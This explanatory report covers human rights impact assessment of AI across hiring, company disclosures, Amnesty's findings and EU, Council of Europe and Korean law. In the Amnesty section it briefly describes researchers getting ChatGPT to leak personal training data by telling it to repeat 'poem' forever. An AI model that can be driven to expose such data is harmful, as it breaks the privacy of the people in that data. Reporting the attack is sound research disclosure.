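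At rollout, the assessment moves from test data to real applicants. A gradual launch is a safeguard, as the Council of Europe points out, because a problem in a pilot affects fewer people. The employer deploying the tool needs its own assessment, since it may set a higher pass mark, receive different applications or let its recruiters trust the tool too much. It should also appoint someone with the training and authority to stop using the tool.

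Marketing, Türk's third stage, gets less attention in most discussions of AI. Kernell and Veiberg describe a developer that knows its algorithm could discriminate but sells it for "efficient hiring" without telling customers about the risk. They consider that developer a contributor to the discrimination. The seller of the invented tool should therefore give buyers the pass rates for men and women, say where it tested the tool and warn them about uses it has not tested. It should not advertise the tool as free of bias when the last test could not show whether it was.

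The size of the harm also depends on sales. If the gap of 75 women per 10,000 applicants is real, 120 employers with 10,000 applicants a year each would wrongly reject 9,000 women a year, 20 times the 450 in the test that led the developer to change its product. A sales team that signs a large contract should tell the people responsible for the assessment, who may otherwise not learn about the contract until much later.

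### Publishing, monitoring and starting again

The Council of Europe recommends publishing both the findings and the plan for dealing with them. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Phase 5* separates reporting back to participants from writing the report. Participants are well placed to notice when a company has left out what they said. A published assessment of the hiring tool should include the first result as well as the corrected one, because employers and applicants need to know what kind of mistake the tool tends to make.

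The company continues to monitor the system for as long as it is in service. The Council of Europe says the system may need a new assessment after changes to the data or the model, a security flaw, a harmful incident, new laws, a shift in how people behave or a new use. It gives the example of a face recognition program made to let people prove their identity, which a concert venue operator then uses to look for petty criminals in the crowd. The people being scanned no longer choose to use the program, even though the software may be identical.

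Selling the invented hiring tool in another country reopens the assessment for the same reason. Suppose 400 of the first 10,000 applicants there belong to a minority whose language the tool reads badly. It passes 12 percent of them (48 people) and 30 percent of everyone else. At the general rate, 120 would pass, so the shortfall is 72 people. That is slightly fewer than the 75 women in the original test, but it is 18 percent of the minority applicants. On the Danish scale, the harm gets a B for scope, compared with a C for the gap between men and women. The developer could not have found this problem at home, because its test data contained no applications in that language.

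The law may be different too. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *New guide to help companies act responsibly, when acting digitally* warns that selling products such as facial recognition in countries without data protection laws can severely harm people's rights. If an employer in such a country asks the developer to put home addresses back into the tool and then keeps them for years, a leak becomes more likely than it was in the first country, so the developer has to reconsider a danger it had eliminated.

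Repeating the full assessment after every small update would be unrealistic, since developers change AI products constantly. The Council of Europe lets each organisation decide exactly which changes trigger a repeat. A sensible rule for the hiring tool would be to retest pass rates after every update and repeat the whole assessment whenever the country, the purpose or the kind of applicant changes.

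### Can anyone grade a right?

The example gives some support to people who think that human rights cannot be scored. One choice about how to count the women moved the first version from C to A, while a large improvement changed none of the severity grades. A letter grade can look like a measurement when it is an opinion. There is also the moral objection that a right belongs to each person, so a woman whom the tool rejects because of her sex is wronged even if she is the only one.

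Kernell and Veiberg would accept much of this. They call severity a relative concept without a universal threshold, and they use grades only to decide which harms a company deals with first, so a harm with three Cs still needs attention. Companies have to set an order somehow. A company that refuses to use grades will follow a manager's instincts or the loudest complaint, and outsiders will find those harder to criticise than a table that gives reasons for each grade.

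This reply holds if the company works through its whole list. It fails if the company uses a grade to decide whether to sell the product, or treats everything below B as acceptable, so severity grades are useful for little besides planning work.

### Companies as their own judges

A developer that has spent millions on a product has an incentive to find it safe. *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, argued that the European Union's plan to impose strict rules only on "high-risk" AI would encourage companies to classify their systems as low risk. Developers may be tempted to do the same under HUDERIA, because the team that wants to build the system also decides whether it needs a full assessment and whether to consult anyone.

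Outsiders can make up for some of this. Consultation brings in people with no stake in the product's success, and publication lets others check the figures. An official body can also take part, as data protection authorities did in the Catalan and Croatian cases, but their involvement means those cases are weak evidence of what a company would do on its own. A school can drop a piece of software without much loss, but a developer that drops its product could go out of business.

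National human rights institutions might eventually do some of the checking. UNDP covered human rights impact assessment in a two-day course for Uzbekistan's Ombudsman's Office in August. A course of that length can teach people what to look for in a company's report, but probably not how to find an error in its statistics.

Expertise is a problem inside companies as well. UNDP promises that users of its toolkit need no legal or technical background and no expensive consultants. But Kernell and Veiberg call human rights expertise "key", and the Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025) concluded from its own cases that assessments need a mixed team with knowledge of AI, fundamental rights and risk management. Its method, which Mantelero also led, is closely related to UNDP's. Employees of a bank and a town council, as well as academics, helped write the Croatian edition, *Model FRIA (Fundamental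 Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025).

The Catalan experience is more convincing than UNDP's promise. In the hiring example, someone had to recognise indirect discrimination, and someone else had to know that a gap of 75 might be due to chance. A small town council can use the toolkit to notice a problem but will often need help to solve it.

The Catalan project tested its method in education, worker management, health care and welfare. According to Politecnico di Torino's *FRIA model* (2025), people with the right background could complete a first round of assessment with limited effort and without a long checklist. This finding comes from the project's own leader, so it needs confirmation from others.

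Another danger of a short form is that a company may fill it in and forget it. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns strongly against reducing an assessment to a checklist. Half of the ten criteria in the Danish Institute's *Key principles for human rights impact assessment of digital business activities* concern how a company carries out the assessment, and a completed form reveals little about that. Meeting all ten criteria also doesn't oblige a company to act on the result.

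### Models without a fixed setting

Every step so far depends on knowing where and on whom the system will be used, which the developer of a general-purpose model does not know.

BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment*, a guide for generative AI, deals with this by having each company in the chain assess its own part. The developer examines what the model can do and which misuses are foreseeable, and the deployer examines what happens in its own setting. The Croatian school shows that the deployer's part is feasible. The school needed to know what could happen to its own pupils if the system used their grades and health data, and didn't have to assess everything a language model can do.

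The developer's half is harder, but the developer can still test the uses it expects. Job applications are an obvious use for a model that reads and summarises text, so its developer can test whether it rates identical applications differently under a man's and a woman's name. The developer can do the same for a few dozen other likely uses and publish the results for deployers. These tests will miss unexpected uses, which the developer has to discover through monitoring and complaints.

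This division of labour fails if the companies involved do not share information. An employer that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model usually cannot see the training data, and the developer may replace the model without saying what has changed. The employer can still count how many men and women pass. If the gap suddenly grows from 75 to 450, the employer will know something is wrong, but perhaps only the developer can find out why.

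## What AI companies had assessed and published by late 2026

Microsoft commissioned the kind of study Türk wants, an assessment of how its generative AI affects human rights, but the assessors started in September 2024, about nineteen months after Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. OpenAI and Anthropic test their major models before release and publish many of the results. Those results mostly cover what a model can do, such as help a hacker, and much less whose rights it may harm.

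### Commitments on paper

Under the Guiding Principles, a company first commits publicly to respecting human rights. Microsoft has a Global Human Rights Statement that covers all its subsidiaries. According to Microsoft's *Respect and promote human rights*, the company aims for "best-in-class" impact assessments and shares "reports, insights, and summaries" with the public, though this does not commit it to publishing the assessments themselves. Meta has had a human rights policy since March 2021, and Google commits on its website to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Guiding Principles.

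In May 2026 Amnesty International asked OpenAI about its human rights policies and practices in military contexts. OpenAI (2026) replied with a letter about its usage policies, its contract with the US Department of War and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The letter does not mention a human rights impact assessment. Amnesty also sent questions to Anthropic, which had not replied when Amnesty released OpenAI's letter, according to Amnesty International's *Global* (2026). A simple web search finds no stand-alone human rights policy at either company, though one may exist.

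OpenAI has at least considered regular assessments. In 2024 it advertised a job that included setting up a framework for assessing the human rights impact of current and future models, according to a copy of the advert on the jobs site Rise. The advert is evidence that OpenAI intended to create the framework, but its letter two years later, a natural place to mention the result, did not mention one.

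Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a list of principles for training its Claude models, drew on sources that included the Universal Declaration and Apple's terms of service, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic therefore tried a version of Türk's idea of giving AI the Declaration "as the task" three years before he proposed it. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a more detailed document, because it wanted Claude to apply broad principles instead of following specific rules mechanically. Both documents can influence how Claude answers a question about torture, but they don't assess how benefit claimants would be affected if a town council's staff used Claude to sort their files.

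### Microsoft's assessments of 2024 and 2025

Microsoft's *Human Rights Transparency Report 2025* (2025) describes two assessments from the year to June 2025. For the first, an outside expert examined the whole company, from its suppliers to the use of its products. The expert's team rated the possible harms by severity, consulted people whose rights were at stake, and then identified five priorities: accessibility, digital safety and privacy, responsible AI, labour rights and employee wellbeing, and responsible sourcing. Microsoft put an executive summary online. The headings alone are not very informative, since "responsible AI" is the name of Microsoft's own programme rather than of a harm.

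The second assessment covered generative AI. Microsoft told Amnesty that an independent firm carried it out between September 2024 and April 2025 and examined the products' full life cycle. In the foreword to its report, Microsoft summarises both studies together, saying they confirmed that its policies address its most serious risks and helped it see where to improve governance, training and consultation. That summary is of little use to customers. A hospital that wants to use Microsoft's AI to summarise patients' records, for example, needs to know whether the assessors examined such a use and what they thought could go wrong.

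Microsoft also reviews individual products before release. Its teams must notify a central office of any "sensitive use", meaning one that could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) records more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features from July 2025 to June 2026. These reviews come at the right time, before release, unlike the eight-month study of 2024 and 2025. But the generative AI reviews average about ten every working day, so most are probably closer to a screening than to that study.

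In one of Microsoft's gravest cases, The Guardian published detailed allegations in 2025 that a unit of Israel's defence ministry had used the company's technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The reporting led Microsoft to redirect an outside investigation that was already under way and, in September, to disable a set of services for the unit. Microsoft has since made it easier for employees to report concerns, and it is strengthening its checks on contracts before signing them.

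### Three older assessments

Shareholders had got Microsoft to publish more detail a few years earlier. They filed a resolution over its work for police and immigration authorities, and withdrew it in October 2021 when the company promised an independent assessment, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*. The law firm Foley Hoag then examined the cloud services and AI that Microsoft licensed to American law enforcement and immigration agencies, and how far Microsoft was responsible if those agencies misused them.

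The report Microsoft published in June 2023 analyzes causation and includes a chapter of recommendations. It also calls Microsoft, the firm's client, "a human rights leader among technology companies" on the first page of its summary. Open MIC, a non-profit that works with shareholders, argued that the assessment fell short of the Guiding Principles. The agencies were already using the products, so the assessment could not influence the decision to sell them. But because the report is public, critics can dispute its reasoning, and shareholders have since pressed Microsoft on whether it followed the firm's advice to assess its military contracts.

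Meta released much less about India, its largest market by number of users. It commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag to study the risks of its platforms there, and the firm interviewed 40 activists, academics and journalists. Meta summarised the results in its first annual human rights report in July 2022. The assessors found that Meta's platforms could be connected to serious harm caused by other people, including hatred that incites violence. They did not determine whether Meta's moderation was biased, which was one of the main accusations against the company in India. Meta did not publish the full assessment. Some secrecy was justified because informants can face reprisals, but Meta could have protected their names and still published the recommendations in full. Like BSR's study of Myanmar, the assessment covered social networks that had been operating for years.

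Google did better with a much smaller product, a tool that recognises celebrities in films and photographs. In 2019, before releasing it, Google had BSR assess the tool, and BSR published a summary. Google offered the tool only to approved media and entertainment companies and let celebrities opt out. A company can therefore assess a narrow AI product before release and tell the public about the assessment. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would take far more work to assess, but its reach also makes an assessment far more important.

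### Scores for rights and scores for safety

World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) scores 14 large technology companies on more than 300 aspects of their policies, grouped into governance, freedom of expression and information, and privacy. Microsoft came first with 50 percent, the same score as in 2022, and no company has scored higher in the last three editions. Most of the companies do not regularly assess how their targeted advertising or the enforcement of their own rules affects users' rights. X, Elon Musk's social network, fell from first place to seventh, with the largest drop in transparency in the index's history.

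The index measures what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent improved the most but still disclosed nothing about government demands for user data. The index does not cover OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI because it was designed for large digital platforms.

These three do appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which ranks nine developers on AI safety but leaves out Microsoft. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, graded the developers on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety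 Index* (2026), and xAI failed with 0.65.

A good place in one ranking is weak evidence of how a developer handles the other subject. "Current harms" overlaps with human rights, but a developer could earn most of its points for work on catastrophic risk. None of these scores shows whether xAI has assessed how its chatbot Grok affects people's rights.

Limited disclosure by companies helps explain why outsiders find such things hard to judge. A third index, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), found that companies still disclose little about their training data. Google, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about their models, such as what kinds of input they accept. Among the six developers scored in every edition, OpenAI and Meta fell from the top in 2023 to the bottom in 2025, while Anthropic rose to second.

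### What the safety documents cover

Developers of frontier AI publish two main kinds of safety document. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. These frameworks usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control. A system card reports how a particular model did in the tests.

Before deployment, OpenAI assesses possible risks "holistically", has people attack the model to find weaknesses and uses scorecards to decide what to fix first, according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI added safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI staff, and another before release. Anthropic has one framework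 for complying with a Californian law and another that remains voluntary and may go further.

This timetable is closer to Türk's "design, roll out and market" than anything in Microsoft's human rights report, because the first review happens before any customer has access. OpenAI could also use these reviews to examine questions about rights, such as whether a model treats men's and women's job applications alike.

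System cards already touch on some rights. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported results on BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks information. The test results are a useful warning sign, but a model can pass and still reject women more often than men when an employer uses it to screen job applications. The table compares what the companies' documents usually contain with what a human rights impact assessment would have to examine.

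| Right | What developers usually publish | What an assessment would add |
|---|---|---|
| Life and safety | Tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks | Who is most exposed, and in which countries |
| Privacy | Steps to limit personal data in training, and tests of whether the model reveals it | Whether people agreed to the collection, and how they can object |
| Non-discrimination | Tests for stereotyped answers | Results in real uses, such as hiring or welfare |
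| Work | Studies of AI's effect on jobs, and codes of conduct for suppliers | The conditions of people who label data, and what they think of them |
| Remedy | Ways for users to report bad answers | A way for people who never used the product to complain and get compensation |

The biggest gaps are in the last two rows. Testing a finished model cannot show what its makers paid the people who labelled its training data. System cards describe a model before or at release, so they cannot cover what the company did for anyone harmed afterwards.

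BSR has tried to fill part of the gap for the whole industry with *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain*, which covers risks and opportunities from suppliers to users and comes with eight practical guides, including one on remedy. A developer can use it as a starting point for assessing its own product.

### Amnesty International's study of generative AI

Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell*, published in May 2026, is mainly about privacy. Amnesty assessed popular tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Midjourney and DeepSeek, against human rights law. It relied on academic studies, press reports, research by other organisations, and the companies' own documents, and did not test the models.

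Developers train large models on huge collections of text and images that software has copied from the web, usually without asking the people concerned. According to reports Amnesty cites, up to 60 percent of the training data for systems like ChatGPT came from one such collection, Common Crawl. In 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to reveal personal data from its training by telling it to repeat the word "poem" forever. Human rights law allows an interference with privacy only if it has a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. Amnesty concludes that indiscriminate copying without consent fails this test, and that models that depend on it therefore violate the right to privacy by design.

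The study also covers discrimination and free expression. When researchers asked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E for pictures of Australian pharmacists, 29.7 percent of the people shown were women, compared with 64 percent of the real profession, and none had dark skin. DeepSeek's R1 model refused to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Reports to an American hotline of child sexual abuse material involving AI rose by 1,325 percent in 2024 but were still a small share of all such reports.

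Much of this evidence is about old models. GPT-3, the model whose training data Amnesty could describe best, came out in 2020, and newer image generators may draw pharmacists differently. The privacy argument is less dated, because Amnesty thinks it highly likely that developers built later models on the same kind of data, and the companies have published too little for anyone to show otherwise.

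The legal conclusion is more open to dispute. By Amnesty's own account, proportionality means that the benefits of an interference must outweigh the harm, yet the study barely covers what people gain from these tools. Amnesty wants governments to ban stand-alone generative AI built on unlawful scraping, which on its reading would include most of the leading chatbots. It suggests small models trained on specialised data instead. Those may be enough for a company's help desk, but they can't do many of the things people now use large models for.

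Amnesty's less drastic demands are close to Türk's. It wants laws to require an impact assessment before deployment and companies to regularly publish assessments that cover particular countries, groups such as children, and changes to products. An assessment just before deployment would come too late for privacy because the developer would already have copied the data, so someone has to consider privacy before collection starts.

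Amnesty wrote to ten companies about its findings, and five replied. OpenAI cited its Model Spec, usage policies and supplier code of conduct. It said it excludes sources that bring together large amounts of personal data and trains its models to refuse requests for private information. Amnesty did not verify these claims. Meta affirmed its commitment to the Guiding Principles, said it lacked time for a detailed answer and sent links to its annual human rights reports and other pages. Intel said it carries out periodic impact assessments but may not control every use of its chips. Amazon had assessed its cloud business in 2025 and drawn up action plans, but had not published them as far as Amnesty knew. Google, DeepSeek, Stability AI, Midjourney and VMware had not replied by publication.

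### Can tests and usage policies replace an assessment?

The companies have a reasonable case. They test the actual model, often with outside testers, and can repeat the tests for each new version, whereas a human rights consultant may need eight months for an assessment. Their usage policies also forbid the worst abuses in every country. OpenAI's policies prohibit using its services for war crimes, torture or mass domestic surveillance, and its contract with the Department of War also bars the department from using the technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI says it will also add technical barriers and station its own staff with the department. BSR, which favours human rights assessments, accepts that companies can build human rights into other kinds of AI assessment.

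Amnesty objects that usage policies shift responsibility from the company to the user and achieve little without enforcement. OpenAI has partly addressed this by promising technical barriers and on-site staff, but outsiders cannot check how well either works. The ban on mass *domestic* surveillance also protects Americans more clearly than anyone else. A human rights impact assessment would have to consider foreigners on the same terms, because human rights do not depend on citizenship.

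Companies can also rewrite their policies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military applications but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the leading developers have also weakened important safety commitments.

Anthropic kept two limits on its military work, against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, when the Pentagon wanted them changed. The Pentagon responded in March 2026 by labelling the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), published by the think tank the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), called the company's stand noteworthy. IHRB could judge the stand because the dispute was public, but few people outside a company learn about the requests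 it quietly accepts.

IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) criticizes a "persistent gap between corporate AI ethics commitments and verifiable practice". The institute wants binding rules on disclosing risks before deployment and on independent audits, and a remedy for people harmed by AI. It concedes that the field has no widely accepted, independent method for checking whether a system respects rights. An auditor at OpenAI, for example, could use agreed tests for cyberattacks but would largely have to invent a way to check whether a system respects the right to work.

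The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *How the UN Forum for Business and Human Rights Could More Effectively* (2025) proposes measuring companies against concrete standards for their own industry, because the Guiding Principles are too broad for this. For AI, such standards might include pass rates in hiring by sex and ethnic group, the pay of data labellers, or the time a company takes to answer a complaint from someone who never signed up for its product.

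The critics are right about publication. Safety testing can cover much of what an assessment would examine about physical danger and some of what it would examine about discrimination, but very little about consent to data collection, working conditions or remedy. On those last three subjects, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to reveal. Publishing a full assessment doesn't make it correct, as the argument over Foley Hoag's report on Microsoft shows, but it allowed Open MIC to say where it thought the lawyers had gone wrong. Outsiders can't do that when a company publishes only a foreword describing its policies as aimed at the right risks.

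## Which laws require an assessment, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known law that requires an assessment like the one Türk wants, but the duty falls on some of the organisations that use AI, not the companies that build it. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed this duty to 2 December 2027, so nobody has had to comply with it yet. South Korea's law, which took effect in January 2026, does cover developers, but it only requires them to make an effort to carry out an assessment.

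### Deployers and developers under the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because people use them in areas such as hiring, education, credit or policing. Others are safety components of products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery.

Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the EU rule that requires certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, meaning the rights in the EU's charter, before they first use it. The rule covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services such as health care or housing, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect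 and what harm those groups risk. They must also plan for human oversight and complaints.

A town council that chose its staff with the hypothetical hiring tool would therefore need an assessment, but a supermarket chain would not, even if it used the same tool to reject a hundred times as many people. This distinction is hard to defend because the rejected applicants lose the same thing in both cases. It was a compromise with the European Parliament, which had wanted nearly all deployers of high-risk systems to carry out assessments.

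The deployer sends its results to the national market surveillance authority on a standard form and updates them when they go out of date. If it has already covered some of the points in a data protection assessment, it only needs to add the rest, according to Springlex (2024). The authority doesn't have to approve the results. The Act also doesn't define which findings should stop a deployer from going ahead, a gap that the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) criticises.

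The penalty is also uncertain. The Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking certain articles, but Article 27 is not one of them. Each EU country decides what happens to a deployer that skips the assessment and whether its own public bodies can be fined at all. Many of the deployers covered by Article 27 are public bodies, so in some countries there may be little penalty for skipping the assessment.

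Developers of high-risk systems have a separate duty, which does carry the €15 million fine. They must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and test the system before selling it. The hiring tool's developer would have to look for discrimination even if the supermarket did not, but it would not have to consult applicants. In most of the listed areas, developers check their own compliance.

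A developer can also decide that a system meant for one of the listed areas poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk. ECNL warned in 2021 that developers might be tempted to do this. The developer must document its reasons and register the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, shortened the registration form but kept the requirement to register, which it calls crucial for public accountability.

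### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines these as large-scale dangers that come from a model's most advanced capabilities, explicitly including harm to fundamental rights. A model is presumed to be covered if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that the models behind the leading chatbots have already passed.

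The method for assessing such a risk is in the Code of Practice, not in the Act itself. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

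Under the safety chapter, developers must always analyse four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must consider threats to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and non-discrimination, at an earlier stage, when they look for other systemic risks. They need to analyse such a threat fully only if they conclude that it is systemic.

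A developer could easily conclude that bias in hiring is employers' responsibility, even though a small bias in a model that thousands of employers build on could deny many people an interview. Under the code, the company initially makes that judgement.

The code largely matches what frontier developers were already publishing. Companies were writing safety frameworks focused on hacking and weapons two years before the code, so it may have reinforced that focus but cannot have created it.

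An older EU law, the Digital Services Act, goes further for social networks and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. They must assess how their design and algorithms affect fundamental rights every year, and again before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact. Independent auditors check their compliance, and fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Facebook did not examine its ranking algorithm in this way in time in Myanmar. It must now do so, but only for risks in the EU. The EU also treats these yearly assessments as the starting point for examining any AI system that a platform builds into its service.

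| Who must assess | What they assess | Since or from | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of high-risk systems | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| Public bodies and certain private deployers | How their own use affects fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 | Each country decides |
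| Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Systemic risks | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| Very large platforms and search engines | Systemic risks, including to fundamental rights | August 2023 | 6 percent of turnover |

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The high-risk rules for hiring, credit, policing and the other listed areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law, which entered into force on 27 July, delayed them by sixteen months, the National Law Review reported. The law also delayed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year.

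EU lawmakers gave practical reasons. The technical standards for compliance and the national bodies that would supervise developers were both late, which made compliance cost more than expected. Most companies in the EU are small, and the EU also cites competitiveness and innovation. The point about standards is strong, because a small firm that spends a year building a compliance system and then learns that the official standard requires something else has wasted money without protecting anyone.

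The case for postponement is weaker for Article 27. A welfare office can write down whom its software affects and how those people can complain without a technical standard. It also needs the developer's account of the system's known risks, but the duty to provide that account was postponed too. Lawmakers could have kept the earlier date for deployers and let them record what they had been unable to find out.

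The delay could also leave more systems exempt from the high-risk rules even after those rules take effect. The Act largely exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their developers later change the design significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The amendments also added a ban that helps Türk's cause. From 2 December 2026 the Act prohibits AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the ban even if it never intended such use, if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the developer had no adequate safeguards. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. Developers therefore have to work out how people might abuse an image generator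 before releasing it. An impact assessment at the design stage would involve the same work, but the ban requires it for only two kinds of harm.

Another change makes it easier to do assessments well. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems could use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias. The European Union now also allows deployers and the developers of other AI to do so where strictly necessary. An employer could use such data to check whether its hiring tool turns away disabled applicants. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also gained powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model. It can fine a company for each day that a breach continues.

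Lawmakers weakened the duty to train staff. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, including its risks, but now only have to take measures to support such knowledge. The new duty does less to address the lack of knowledge Türk complained about in February. Fazlioglu writes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that deployers also received "greater allowances" under Article 27.

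### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries outside Europe can join. Under Article 16, each party must have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). These measures must take account of how severe and probable the risks are, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and written records.

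The treaty places the duty on governments, which decide how to pass it on. Several of the stricter requirements, including testing a system before its first use and considering the views of people whose rights are at risk, apply only "where appropriate". Parties must also assess whether certain uses need a ban or a moratorium, measures Bachelet proposed in 2021, but the treaty does not require them to adopt either.

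The convention covers public authorities and private actors working for them. For other companies, each government chooses between applying the convention's rules and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the rules, while Ukraine chose other measures. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights thinks this choice leaves a gap in protection, and is also concerned about the exemptions for national security and defence. The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. This exemption matters for design, the first of Türk's stages.

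The treaty is not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, including at least three by the Council's member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. In October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. If both requirements were met in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

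The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 and declared that it would apply it to companies through the AI Act. On 7 May, its negotiators had agreed to postpone the most relevant parts of that Act. Once the convention is in force, parties will have to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what they have done, but the convention sets no fines and no court enforces it.

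### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring, lending, transport and public services. A company that offers a product or service using such AI, whether it developed the AI itself or built on someone else's, must "endeavour" to assess the effect on people's basic rights beforehand. Public bodies buying high-impact AI must give priority to products whose makers have carried out an assessment.

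This wording covers developers before they sell, so it is closer to Türk's demand than Article 27 of the EU Act. But the Korean law's maximum fine is 30 million won, around $20,000, for offences such as failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and there is no fine for skipping the assessment. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that skips the assessment risks losing a public contract to a competitor that did one, which could matter more than a fine to a firm that sells mainly to hospitals or ministries.

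The Korean approach costs little to try. Within a few years, observers will be able to see whether public buyers prefer assessed products in practice and whether companies do more than fill out a form.

### Due diligence and the push to deregulate

The EU also has a law on human rights due diligence for large companies in every industry, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024. It originally covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. In 2025 the Commission proposed to narrow it, arguing that the paperwork was putting European firms at a disadvantage to foreign competitors and that large companies were passing the burden on to small suppliers.

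Türk objected on 21 November 2025, three days before his first Frankenstein speech. In OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights says revised EU corporate sustainability rules* (2025), he regretted proposals that would restrict what companies can ask their suppliers, since companies would then find fewer abuses. He also argued that the changes could add to companies' costs. If the directive departed too far from the Guiding Principles, companies might have to run two systems, one for EU law and another for everyone else. Many had already invested in the international method and considered it efficient.

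Lawmakers narrowed the directive anyway in the text they settled on in December. It now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and to foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover. Companies have to comply from July 2029. Lawmakers also removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability and capped fines at 3 percent of turnover. But they dropped the Commission's plan to confine the checks mainly to direct suppliers. Companies can therefore still start where harm is most likely or most severe, which is what Türk had most wanted to keep.

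The directive's reach over AI was limited from the start. It covers a company's suppliers, which could include the firms that employ data labellers, but not what customers do with a product. The developer of a hiring tool could comply fully without ever considering the applicants whom employers reject with it. The narrowing still does harm, because smaller AI companies that rely on low-paid labellers will now be exempt.

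On 17 March 2026, Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, warned that the push to roll back rules for the sake of competitiveness could send "a disastrous message that human rights are secondary to deregulation", according to the Council of Europe. He accepted simplification as long as it did not remove safeguards.

O'Flaherty's warning followed a two-day meeting with eight experts from campaign groups, where he heard one side of the argument. The summary of their views, the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' *Governing generative AI* (2026), reports that companies were pausing or reversing reforms because they expected the rules to change. Businesses should take this seriously, because a firm that prepared early for August 2026 has paid for work its competitors could put off, and may wait longer next time. The experts also said that the Digital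 Services Act had led many companies to improve their risk assessments and content moderation, which is evidence that binding rules can work.

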